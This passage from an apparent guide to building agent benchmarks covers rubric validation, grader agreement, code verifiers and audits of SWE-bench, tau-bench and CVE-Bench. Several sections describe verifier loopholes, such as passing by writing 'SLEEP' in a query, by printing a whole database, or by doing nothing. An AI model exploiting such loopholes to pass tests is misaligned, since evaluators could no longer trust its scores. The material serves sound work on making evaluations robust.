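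*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) separates objective and subjective requirements within each rubric. The benchmark has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts. Each question has its own factual criteria. One specialist drafted them, using product documentation, their own tests and sometimes a model's draft, and a second specialist checked them. For a question about how people hide their use of the anonymity network Tor, a reply earns points for confirming that governments can find and block the network's unlisted entry points, known as bridges, and for avoiding the false claim that governments can easily block all of them.

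The delivery criteria are the same for every question and cover qualities such as relevance, clarity and tone. Meiklejohn and colleagues based them on earlier research and on faults they noticed in models' advice, such as overwhelming someone already under stress. The two groups of criteria have separate results, so readers can see whether a model lost points for bad advice or for presenting good advice badly.

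### Whether experts agree on the labels

The person who sorts the requirements may misjudge some of them. A simple check is to have two experts label the same requirements independently and compute Cohen's kappa. Suppose they label 200 requirements. Both call 130 objective and 40 subjective, and they disagree on the other 30, with 15 in each direction. They agree on 85% of the requirements, which gives a kappa of about 0.62.

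The experts should also label each item by whether a program could decide it, and compute a separate kappa for those labels. A single kappa for all four classes would not distinguish disputes about whether a program could decide an item from disputes about whether the item is objective. A dispute about programs affects cost and error rates, and the experts can settle it by trying to write the program. A dispute about objectivity affects what the score means. To settle it, the expert who calls the item subjective should describe a response on which two good graders would differ. If nobody can think of one, the item is probably objective.

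The sample should come from many tasks. With only the twelve invoice items, one changed label would shift raw agreement by eight percentage points.

### Comparing agreement class by class

Two experts can both call an item objective and then grade it differently. A stronger test of the sort is to have several people grade the same responses independently, then compare their agreement on objective and subjective items. If the sort is sound, they should agree more on the objective ones.

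Few benchmarks tag every criterion as objective or subjective, and fewer still report agreement for each tag. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI tutors, tags each of its 15,220 criteria as objective (for example, factual accuracy) or subjective (for example, empathy). Three experts graded each of 2,475 criteria. Agreement was 0.75 among the experts and 0.78 between the judge and the experts, but these figures pool the two tags. Publishing separate figures from the existing ratings would show whether the tags predict agreement.

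Several other studies publish agreement for individual criteria, which allows a rough comparison. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares model judges with the majority vote of human annotators. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares a judge with human graders on programmers' code review comments. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) measures agreement among three human annotators on replies by AI tutors. The table pairs a more factual criterion from each study with one that seems to depend more on the grader's judgment.

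| Source | Measure | More factual criterion | Criterion with more room for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meiklejohn and colleagues | Correlation, judge and experts | Factual criteria: 0.96 | Delivery criteria: 0.78 |
| *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* | Agreement, judges and humans | Addresses requirements: 78–84% | Clear execution: 50–66% |
| *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* | Kappa, judge and humans | Relevance: 0.85 | Clarity: 0.64 |
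| *EduFair-Bench* | Krippendorff's alpha, humans only | Recognises the student's mistake: 1.00 | Corrective tone: 1.00 |

Most of these figures fit the expected pattern, but they are weak evidence for it. The first three rows compare a judge with people, so a low figure could mean either that people disagree about the criterion or that the judge applies it badly. In HelpBench, two researchers discussed each expert score until they agreed, so the benchmark has no figure for how often specialists differ on delivery. Its correlations may also be somewhat too high, because Meiklejohn and colleagues kept adjusting the judge's instructions until its correlation with the expert scores stopped improving.

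In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), twelve people and three model judges graded 24 explanations of software failures. The judges and people agreed well on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action. They agreed less on whether it was brief enough, and the people also disagreed more with one another on that criterion. The sample is small, but the disagreement among people supports classifying brevity as subjective, because it can't be explained by the model judges' errors.

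The annotators in EduFair-Bench agreed perfectly on tone, which shows how well anchors may work. Each criterion came with a short decision procedure, which the annotators refined in four rounds of workshops. But they measured agreement on the same 180 tutor replies they had used to refine the wording, so agreement on new replies could well be lower.

Other breakdowns are inconclusive. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) contrasts objective items, on which judges and people gave similar scores, with subjective ones, on which they diverged. It illustrates the contrast with four chosen items of each kind, too few to estimate a difference. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) divides criteria by importance instead. Two judges agreed least on the "nice-to-have" criteria (kappa 0.48), but an unimportant criterion isn't necessarily subjective.

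Low agreement doesn't prove that an item is subjective. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) examined why doctors disagreed when grading health advice. Value-laden wording in the criteria explained only 1.2% of the variation. Gaps in the available information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had almost no effect. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and the features they examined didn't explain it. A builder who finds low agreement on an "objective" item should therefore return to question 1 and check what information the graders had.

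High agreement can also mislead when it comes from repeated runs of the same judge. Shergadwala had four models grade 320 texts, 90 times each. On performance reviews, repeated verdicts agreed 99.88% of the time for objective items and 99.98% for subjective ones. On career statements, the figures were 99.30% and 99.99%. By this measure, tone would look more objective than word counts. The comparison therefore needs several people who grade independently.

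### Grading the same item by code and by judge

When both a program and a judge could grade an objective item, the builder can run both on the same responses and count how often they disagree. For the unpaid total in the invoice memo, a program extracts every amount and looks for the correct one, while a judge reads the memo with the correct figure beside it. A person then examines each disagreement and decides which grader was wrong.

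If the program rejected "41.3k", or passed a memo that gave the right figure as the total already *paid*, the item needs a reader. If the judge overlooked two swapped digits, the item may be better checked by code. If the person can't tell which verdict is right, the wording isn't as objective as the builder thought. The person should also check some verdicts on which the two graders agreed, because both can make the same mistake.

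The test needs a fair number of responses. If the builder finds no conflicts in 60, the true conflict rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Shergadwala's results show why a judge with consistent verdicts still needs this check. One item asked whether a performance review was within 200 words. The judges' verdicts hardly ever changed between runs, but the word counts they gave as their reason did. On average, a judge's most common count appeared in only 19% of its explanations. A judge might give a count of 185 in one run and 192 in another, and pass the text both times. The study measured consistency, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong. But near the limit, a miscount of a few words could make the verdict wrong, and a program can count the words exactly.

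### Ranking systems on each half

Another check is to rank the tested systems separately on the code half and the judged half, then compare the two rankings. Lai and colleagues did this for ten models, each limited to 20 steps per task, and report close agreement, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). This may be because both halves measure one underlying ability, or because the judged half adds so little to the ranking that the benchmark could do without it.

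The published pass rates allow a test of both, but the result depends on how unfinished work is counted. Agents that ran out of steps never reached some of the judged checks. Leaving those checks out of the judged half gives the correlation of 0.90. Counting them as failures, as a model's overall score does, lowers it to 0.70. For the eight strongest models, the correlation is 0.60. These models are within seven percentage points of one another on each half, so small differences can reorder them.

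The lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash ranks fourth of the ten on the code checks but eighth on all scored checks, so removing the judge would change the published order. The model ranks lower overall because it never reached 10.8% of the judged checks. It ranks second on the ones it did reach, so poor writing isn't the reason. In this case the judged half mostly adds information about whether the agent finished the job, which better code checks might also detect.

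The results don't show that the benchmark measures a single ability either. Lai and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.02) between finding the right visual evidence and resolving the conflict. This figure can be reproduced from the published table using two groups of *code* checks: whether the agent opened the required image, and whether certain content was correct. Checks that share a grader can therefore measure different abilities, and two groups within the code half can rank the models in unrelated ways even though the two halves broadly agree overall.

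The figure of 0.90 is not very precise, because with only ten models a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.98. Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about objective and subjective items, since the judged half of CLASHarness seems to consist mostly of factual questions. Lai and colleagues also tested the judge in other ways. Its three votes were unanimous on 97.5% of items, and its agreement with two other model judges reached a kappa of at least 0.90. They acknowledge that they did not compare it with people.

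HelpBench provides better evidence because its delivery criteria really are more subjective. Meiklejohn and colleagues publish separate factual and delivery results for eleven models. On criteria that reward what a reply should contain, the rank correlation between the two is about zero, and Grok 4 ranks first on facts but ninth on delivery. On criteria about what a reply should avoid, the correlation is about 0.4, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

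The delivery criteria change the ranking, but it is harder to say whether they improve it, because the judge is less reliable on delivery and random errors alone can lower a correlation. A builder can test for random error by randomly splitting the questions into two sets and ranking the models on delivery in each. If the two rankings agree, the criteria measure something stable, though it may be a bias of the judge.

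A high correlation between the two halves isn't a sufficient reason to remove the judged half. Both can produce the same ranking of systems and still pass different attempts, and a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know which attempts deserve to pass as much as how the systems rank.

### What to do with an item that fails

An item fails validation when experts can't agree on whether it is objective or subjective, when people grade a supposedly objective item differently, or when the code and the judge often give conflicting results. If the graders all had the evidence they needed, the builder has four options.

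**Rewriting the requirement with anchors** is usually worth trying first because it keeps the requirement. In *Evaluating AI Agents*, the financial AI company Hebbia replaces the question "is this chart type appropriate?" with specific rules, such as a line chart for continuous trends and a bar chart for separate categories. It replaces "good title" with a descriptive title of 5–10 words without units. Hebbia publishes no figures on whether this helped. Anchors that are too exact reduce disagreement but fail good work. The title rule, for example, would fail an excellent title of eleven words.

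The builder should test a rewritten item on new responses and with human graders. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made model judges agree more with one another but not with people, so higher agreement among judges does not by itself show that a rewrite worked.

An item in the wrong class should be moved. If a judge is checking a word limit, code should check it instead. An item whose program keeps rejecting valid answers should go to the judge. If well-informed experts still differ on an "objective" item, it should become an anchored item, and this should be stated in the benchmark's description.

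**Separate reporting** suits items that matter to users but that graders can't apply consistently enough to support the main score. It can reveal differences between models that score the same on other criteria. In HelpBench, Qwen 3, GLM 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2 all met 83% of the factual criteria for what a reply should contain, but Qwen 3 committed 86% of the listed delivery faults, compared with 36% for GLM 4.6 and 34% for DeepSeek 3.2. Separate reporting also keeps the objective results independent of a judge. Lai and colleagues, for example, can report without one that even the best models fail more than 58% of the closing actions in their tasks, such as releasing a shared file.

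Dropping items is the easiest way to raise agreement, and it is sometimes right. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed subjective and unverifiable items because they needed items with definite answers to test LLM judges. A benchmark that tests professional work has less reason to drop such items, because its users may care about exactly those.

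*CalibratedRubric* (2026) automates the choice. It estimates how consistently at least three model judges grade each item and removes items that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the kappa between judges and people from 0.66 to 0.74 on one set of tasks. The kappa rose because items were removed, not because the judges got better at grading. On the same tasks, the judges answered yes 56–63% of the time and people 47%, and the filter did not fully remove that difference. The filter also misses any mistake that all the judges share.

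Dropping items can weaken a rubric more than their number suggests. If the builder of the invoice task drops items 11 and 12, the ten remaining items are all objective, but none covers how the memo reads. An agent could then put the unpaid total in the last line of a page of ledger codes and still get full marks. Before dropping an item, the builder should check whether another item would catch the same fault. If none would, the builder should remove that fault from the description of what the benchmark covers.

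## Writing the verifier and finding its errors

Someone has to write a check for each requirement that the builder assigns to code. Errors in these checks are easy to overlook because they look like errors by the AI system. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark for coding agents that restore software to working order, reports 28 defects that the researchers found in their own verifiers. Of these, 24 were false fails. The researchers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

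### Kinds of code check

The table describes seven common kinds of check. The last column gives Lu and colleagues' name for each in FrontierCode, the benchmark that tests whether maintainers would accept an agent's code.

| Kind of check | What goes in | What runs | What counts as a pass | Name in FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour tests | The agent's code and hidden test files | The hidden tests | Every test passes | Classical |
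| Regression tests | The agent's code and the project's existing tests | The existing tests, before and after the change | No test that passed before now fails | Command |
| Build and lint commands | The agent's code | The project's own commands for building the program and checking its style | The command finishes without an error | Command |
| Final state | The files, database or application as the agent left them | A comparison with the correct state | The required parts match | None |
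| Scope | A list of the agent's changes | A comparison with limits on files and lines | The changes stay within the limits | Scope |
| The agent's own tests | Tests that the agent wrote, and code that lacks the right behaviour | The agent's tests | The tests fail | Reverse-classical |
| Adapted tests | The agent's code and the reference tests | A model edits the tests or the code so that they fit together, then the tests run | Every adapted test passes | Adaptive classical |

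FrontierCode's remaining method, "prompt", is in the judged half of the benchmark. A model reviews the change against a written instruction, and the change passes if the model's score reaches a threshold. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, but Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the same overall design.

Behaviour tests stay hidden because an agent that saw them could write code that works only for the tested cases. In SWE-bench, behaviour tests must fail on the original code and pass on the fixed code, while a separate set of regression tests must pass on both, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GameEngineBench, the game programming benchmark, grades each attempt in a fresh container, a sealed copy of the system that the agent never touched. Its hidden tests replace any test folder the agent left behind.

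The verifier also has to confirm that the tests ran. La and colleagues fail an attempt if the number of completed tests differs from the number the testing software found at the start, or if it found none. A verifier that only counted failures would pass an attempt that crashed before the first test.

A behaviour test must run enough of the system to show whether the requirement is met. La and colleagues test each requirement at the simplest level that can fully show this. Their example is a player's health in an online game. Reading the code can show that a programmer marked the health value for sending to other players. Running one function can show that the damage calculation is right, and a small simulated world can show that the damage reaches the character. But only a session with a server and a second player can show that the second player's machine receives the new value.

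For regression tests, SWE Atlas first runs the project's tests on the original code to record which ones pass. Without this baseline, the verifier could penalize the agent for a test that was already failing.

Build and lint commands are the easiest checks to write because many projects already have them. In FrontierCode's warning-message task, the project's instructions require contributors to run a command that also reformats the code, and to make sure no changes are left to make. A verifier can run the same command.

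Final-state checks are common when the agent's job is to change data or operate an application. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers these and other checks. For final-state checks, it requires the correct answer to include every state a successful agent could produce. The comparison must also cover things the agent should have left alone, and the state must be complex enough that a trivial change won't match it.

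One example comes from CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The verifier searched the database log for the command SLEEP, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. Zhu and colleagues found that this error inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

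State checks can also stop working after release. OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, used live websites for some tasks, and changes to those sites broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. This lowered one leading agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. Frozen copies of the sites would have prevented these failures.

Scope checks compare the agent's changes with limits that the builder sets in advance. In FrontierCode, these limits specify which files the agent may change or must delete, how many lines it may change, and how much the code may grow. To set a line limit, the builder has to know roughly how long a good solution can be, and a tight limit may rule out a valid approach. All of these limits can be checked mechanically, but FrontierCode can also use a model to judge whether a change stays within, say, a single function.

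### Tests of the agent's own tests

Many coding tasks require the agent to write tests. Running those tests on correct code reveals little, since a test that checks nothing also passes, so FrontierCode requires them to fail on the original code. But a test can fail there for a trivial reason. In the warning-message task, any test that calls the new function will fail because the function doesn't exist yet, whatever the test goes on to check.

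SWE Atlas avoids this with a mutation check, which runs the agent's tests twice. The tests must pass on the working code, then fail or stop with an error when a stub (a placeholder that does nothing) replaces the code under test. The stub keeps the function's name, so a missing name can't cause the failure.

In the email task from paperless-ngx, GPT-5.4's test passed on the stub because everything it checked is also true when the function does nothing. The reference solution instead uses cases where the function has to change something. For example, it checks that deleting messages shrinks the mailbox from three messages to one. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same pattern in other failed attempts, where agents wrote many tests with weak conditions.

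A function that does nothing is easy to detect. A test that fails when no messages are deleted may still pass a function that deletes one too many. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) sets a harder standard by running an agent's tests against several correct and several incorrect fixes for the same issue. The correct fixes reveal tests that accept only one way of solving the problem.

### Tests that a model adapts

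Suppose a task requires a function that removes expired login sessions but doesn't name it. If the hidden test calls `clear_expired` and the agent has named its function `purge_sessions`, an ordinary test would fail the solution. FrontierCode's tool mutagent has a language model edit the test or the application's code so that the names match, then runs the test as usual.

The final run is deterministic, but it depends on a model's earlier judgment about which of the agent's functions corresponds to the one in the test and whether the difference between them is superficial. This is easy to judge when only the names differ, but harder if the agent's function returns the number of removed sessions and the test expects a list of them. A good solution fails if the model edits too little, but too much editing may repair the fault that the test should have found, especially when the model changes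 the application's code.

A builder who uses this method should therefore treat the adapting model as a judge, by keeping its edits for inspection and testing it on solutions with known faults. Alternatively, the builder can put the required names in the task. In SWE Atlas, 64% of refactoring tasks specify the interface the new code must have. Specifying the names avoids the extra judgment but gives the agent more guidance than a human colleague might get.

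### Four flaws in SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, whose public set has 731 tasks from the history of real software projects. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined the flagged tasks.

In the first review, AI agents ran tests, inspected the project's files and investigated failed attempts. A researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the prompt, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the filter's analysis, and they judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn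 its recommendation to use it.

The audit sorts the flaws into four main categories:

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | The tests require details of the solution that the prompt doesn't mention | False fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The prompt omits a requirement that the tests enforce and the agent can't reasonably infer | False fail |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests miss part of what the prompt requires | False pass |
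| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | False fail |

The older benchmark SWE-bench Verified has clear examples of the first three. One task requires diagrams made by pylint, a tool that inspects Python code, to show the types of variables. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt never mentions. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs.

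Another task comes from the mathematics library sympy. The original developer fixed three issues in one change, but the prompt describes only one of them. The tests cover all three, so agents often fixed the described issue correctly but still failed the tests.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) gives an example of low coverage from the web framework Django. The task changes `escape()`, which makes text safe to show on a web page. A second function, `urlize()`, processes web addresses and has to work with the new output. The tests check only what `escape()` returns, so they accept a patch that leaves `urlize()` wrong.

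A prompt would be misleading if it asked for amounts in pounds while the tests expected pence.

An over-strict test and an underspecified prompt can look the same in the results, since correct-looking work fails in both cases. The builder has to decide whether the detail missing from the prompt matters. The builder should add it if it does and otherwise remove the check from the test.

Low coverage also has two forms, which *SWE-ABS* (2026) calls coverage gaps and semantic blind spots. In a coverage gap, no test runs the affected code, and standard software can find the lines that never ran. In a semantic blind spot, a test runs the code but accepts a result that only looks right. *SWE-ABS* finds these blind spots by generating plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds new tests that reject them.

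### How far the audits' numbers reach

OpenAI's two reviews agreed more closely on how many tasks were broken than on why. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases. The engineers chose low coverage as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks (about 69), while the agent-assisted review chose it in 4.1% (about 30).

Even the higher figure is probably too low, because neither review examined the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts wrong work doesn't produce such a record.

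Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. Some of these have lenient tests. In others, the model may have guessed the required detail or remembered the original solution from its training data.

OpenAI's earlier audit, published in February 2026, found flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests for functions that the prompt didn't describe, and 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

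But OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. Tasks with unfair tests are overrepresented in such a sample, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark that experts had already reviewed. Three experts had examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and the reviewers had discarded more than two-thirds.

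An audit of failures can't find false passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own sample of 150 failed attempts from five benchmarks. *UTBoost* (2025) looked for false passes by generating extra tests for SWE-bench, and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with insufficient tests. Of 584 AI-written patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. SWE-bench Verified therefore has both false passes and false failures, and a builder who investigates only surprising failures will make the tests more lenient without finding the wrong answers they already accept.

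### A score of 38% for doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case of false passes in tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passed all of these tasks. It scored 38% on the airline part, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

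The database comparison was correct but incomplete. A good agent would also look up the booking, apply the rule and tell the customer why the change isn't possible, and no check covered those steps.

A few other tasks had the opposite weakness. Their verifier searched the reply for specific text from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

The first problem persists in the benchmark's successor, tau2-bench. Zhang and colleagues tested 146 of its airline and banking tasks and found 24 in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. In 23 of these, no other check counts towards the score, so an empty attempt gets full marks.

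Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they graded outcomes, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves.

### Testing the verifier

A builder can find many of these errors before release by running the verifier on work whose correctness is already known.

The first test of a verifier is to run it on the reference solution, which must pass. If the solution fails, the cause may be the computing environment rather than the verifier. Zhang and colleagues couldn't get the reference solution to pass in their setup for 22 of 66 Terminal-Bench tasks. They excluded these tasks but didn't count them as defective.

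A reference solution that passes the verifier doesn't prove that the task is fair, because the solution and the check may share an assumption. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* describes accuracy thresholds that an agent couldn't meet using the prescribed method, although the reference solution met them. The researchers found these thresholds by solving every case exactly as instructed and recording the resulting error.

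The next step is to run the verifier on an empty answer, which must fail for the right reason. In GameEngineBench, the unfinished project that the agent receives has to build successfully and then fail on the missing behaviour. A failure caused by a faulty test file doesn't show that the tests can detect that missing behaviour.

A plausible wrong answer is a harder test of a verifier than an empty attempt. The builder can make one of these near misses by removing a step from the reference solution or changing a value slightly. Zhang and colleagues did this for tau2-bench and found 33 tasks whose verifier rejected an empty attempt but accepted at least one near miss. On average, these verifiers caught only 53% of a task's near misses. The researchers also tested DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose handwritten tests they consider the strongest they examined. In 36 of 106 tasks, a reference solution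 still got full marks after they removed one block of its changes.

People can produce more inventive wrong answers. FrontierCode's task authors act as lazy or dishonest programmers and try to pass with work they know is incomplete. Cognition also has its agent Devin look for ways to cheat.

Before counting an accepted answer as a verifier error, the builder must confirm that the answer is wrong. The official Terminal-Bench tests accepted 44 of 133 altered reference solutions, but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement, in some cases because the alteration had only removed a printed message. The tests had wrongly accepted the other ten.

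The verifier must then accept a valid alternative solution. Zhang and colleagues generated alternatives for tau2-bench by adding harmless steps to the reference solution, and the verifiers accepted them all. These small changes wouldn't have exposed the pylint flaw, because the solution would still contain the required function name. A better alternative comes from someone who has read the prompt but not the reference solution.

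The builder can also test whether this collection of answers is varied enough. Zhang and colleagues delete one check at a time and see whether the verifier now gives any answer the wrong verdict. If it doesn't, either the check is redundant or the collection needs an answer that only this check would catch.

Repeated runs reveal unstable tests, which give different results for the same work. Zhang and colleagues ran each SWE-bench Verified test suite three times and excluded two tasks whose results changed. Three runs reliably catch only the most unstable tests. A test that fails at random 10% of the time has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing three times in a row. The builder would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once.

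Timing is a common cause of unstable test results. GameEngineBench's tests check repeatedly until the expected state appears or a time limit runs out, rather than waiting a fixed number of seconds for an event. When La and colleagues regraded every attempt, only 10 of 11,307 individual test results changed.

The builder should then link every test to a stated requirement. This shows which tests may enforce something the prompt never mentioned, as in the sympy task, and which requirements have no test. La and colleagues linked 1,032 of their 1,114 tests to requirements. The other 82 probably did little harm, because 819 of the 821 attempts that ran but failed at least one test had failed a linked one.

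Once the checks are otherwise finished, experts should review a sample of the verifier's verdicts. The sample should include both passes and failures, and the experts should reach their own verdict before they see the verifier's. For GameEngineBench, La and colleagues randomly drew 39 of the 110 tasks, balanced across projects and between single-player and networked tests. They took one attempt per task from each of the same five AI systems, for a total of 195. One expert reviewed 112 attempts and the other 113, with 30 in common. The experts had three initial disagreements, which were caused by unclear specifications, and settled them by discussion.

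The 195 upheld verdicts are weaker evidence than 195 independent cases would be, because one bad test can affect all five attempts at a task. The sample is closer to 39 independent cases. If six of the 110 tasks had faulty tests, a random draw of 39 tasks would miss all six about 7% of the time. A builder who mainly wants to find faulty tests should spend the same amount of expert time reviewing more tasks, with fewer attempts per task.

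### Two checks for the invoice task

In the invoice task, the workbook's totals must match the source records (requirement 2), and it must contain no duplicate entries (requirement 3). Suppose the workbook has a row for each invoice, a total for each supplier and a grand total. A first version of the two checks might look like this in Python:

```python
def totals_match(workbook, invoices):
    return workbook.grand_total == sum(i.pence for i in invoices)

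def no_duplicates(workbook):
    entries = [(r.supplier, r.invoice_number) for r in workbook.rows]
    return len(entries) == len(set(entries))
```

The first check adds up the source invoices, in pence to avoid rounding errors, and compares the result with the workbook's grand total. The second lists the supplier and invoice number in each row, then compares the length of that list with the length of a Python set made from it. A set keeps only one copy of each entry, so the lengths differ if any combination is repeated.

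The builder runs both checks on five test workbooks:

| Test workbook | Totals check | Duplicates check |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass |
| Empty workbook | Fail | Pass |
| One invoice under the wrong supplier | Pass (**false pass**) | Pass |
| One invoice entered twice | Fail | Fail |
| One invoice paid in two instalments, with a row for each | Pass | Fail (**false fail**) |

The false pass occurs because moving an invoice to another supplier makes two supplier totals wrong but leaves the grand total unchanged. The check should compare each supplier's total. The false fail occurs because the two legitimate instalments share a supplier and an invoice number. Adding the payment reference to each entry fixes this.

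The empty workbook passes the duplicates check correctly, since it has no duplicates. It also opens, and the source files are unchanged, so it meets three of the five code requirements. As in tau-bench, these checks are safe only if an attempt must also pass checks that require real work.

After the second repair, the duplicates check passes even if an agent enters the same invoice twice, in full, against two different payments, because the payment references differ. The builder should add a workbook with this error to the collection, add a rule to the verifier that the rows for one invoice can't total more than its amount, and run the verifier on all six workbooks again.

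## Writing yes/no criteria with domain experts

Seven of the twelve requirements in the invoice task concern the memo, and a judge will grade them. The criterion "It names the three invoices that have no matching payment" is clear to the person who built the task and knows which invoices those are, but a judge with only the memo and that sentence can't tell whether the memo names the right ones. Much of the work of writing a rubric is putting what an expert knows into words that someone else can apply.

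### What makes a criterion usable

A criterion should be atomic, self-contained and decidable from the evidence that the judge will have.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics, defines an atomic criterion as one with "exactly one independently fail-able requirement". To test for this, the writer tries to imagine work that meets one part of the criterion but fails another. If such work could exist, the criterion contains at least two requirements. The word "and" is a common sign of this, according to the rubric-writing guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026).

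A self-contained criterion includes the facts needed to judge a response. The same guidelines reject "Mentions the capital city of Canada" and accept "Mentions the capital city of Canada is Ottawa". Any judge model could check the capital of Canada without being given the answer, but it could not check the unpaid total in a company's ledger unless someone supplied the figure.

A judge needs the right evidence, as well as clear wording, to decide whether a criterion is met. PaperBench (Starace et al.) sorts its criteria into three types and gives the judge different files for each. The judge reads the source code to decide whether the agent wrote the right code, and reads both the source code and the log to decide whether an experiment ran. To decide whether the results match the original paper, it reads the log and the output files but not the source code, so it can't credit a result just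 because the code looks as if it would produce one.

### Three criteria for the invoice memo

| Fault | Poor criterion | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Bundled | The memo lists the unpaid invoices and puts the main point first. | (a) The memo identifies invoices 1043, 1067 and 1112 as having no matching payment. (b) The first two sentences give the overall result of the reconciliation. |
| Vague | The memo recommends a sensible next step. | The memo recommends a specific action on at least one of the three unpaid invoices, such as asking the supplier for a statement. |
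| Assumes unstated knowledge | The memo gives the correct unpaid total. | The memo gives the total of the three unpaid invoices as £41,300, in any format. |

Criterion (a) still covers three invoices, and a memo could name only two of them. Whether to split it again depends on how the finance director will use the list. If each invoice found saves someone work, three criteria give fair credit for finding two. If the director will treat the list as complete, a list with one missing is wrong, and a single criterion is better.

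The new version of the next-step criterion is easier to apply, but it would fail a memo whose best advice was about the largest mismatch instead of an unpaid invoice. Before settling on the wording, the builder should ask the expert what other good answers would look like.

### The parts of a criterion

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 60 software tasks with 1,287 criteria written by senior engineers. The Surge AI team keeps the real criteria secret but has published one that it wrote as an illustration. It concerns webhooks, automatic messages that one company's server sends to another when something happens, such as a payment. If the receiving server reports an error, the sender tries again later. In the example, a user wants the server to answer failed messages with HTTP 200, the code for success, so that partners stop retrying. If an agent does only this,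 the company may lose those messages for good.

| Part | Purpose | Webhook example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Defines what must be true of the work | The agent either prevents the loss of failed messages or warns the user about it |
| Notes for the grader | Settle borderline and unexpected cases | Any design that preserves the messages passes, such as saving a copy first. Reporting success with no copy and no warning fails |
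| Severity | Shows how much a miss matters | Critical |
| Category | Records why the criterion is in the rubric | "Dodged bullet", for avoiding a plausible mistake |
| Dimensions | Name the behaviour that the criterion measures | Thought partnership and communication |

The statement is atomic even though it contains an "or", because it has a single requirement, that the user doesn't lose messages without knowing it, and two ways to meet it. Without the notes, a judge might pass only the design it would have chosen itself. Nearly all the benchmark's criteria have such notes. Each task also gives the judge background on the codebase, including file and line references.

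Each criterion has one of four severity levels. "Crux" criteria cover the point of the task, and "critical" ones cover faults that would ruin the work. Both are gating criteria, so missing one fails the attempt. Missing "major" or "minor" criteria never does. The judge doesn't see these labels. Software applies them after grading, so the builders can change the pass rule without regrading. Other benchmarks use numerical weights. PaperBench weights each requirement by its importance, not its difficulty.

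Sorting criteria into categories helps in checking what a rubric covers. In sudo L7, 68% of the criteria concern the work the request needs, 25% concern plausible mistakes, and 7% give extra credit for going further. A rubric with no criteria about plausible mistakes probably covers only what the user thought to mention.

### Criteria that penalise harm

Some criteria describe a fault, and a response that has it loses points. In the HealthBench example about insulin, a response loses 8 points for inventing clinical information. The rubric for the invoice memo should also deduct points for any invoice that the memo wrongly lists, because an agent could meet criterion (a) by listing all 120 invoices as unpaid.

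A criterion's wording has to match the sign of its points. If the HealthBench criterion were worded "does not invent clinical information" and carried −8 points, every reply that met it would lose 8 points.

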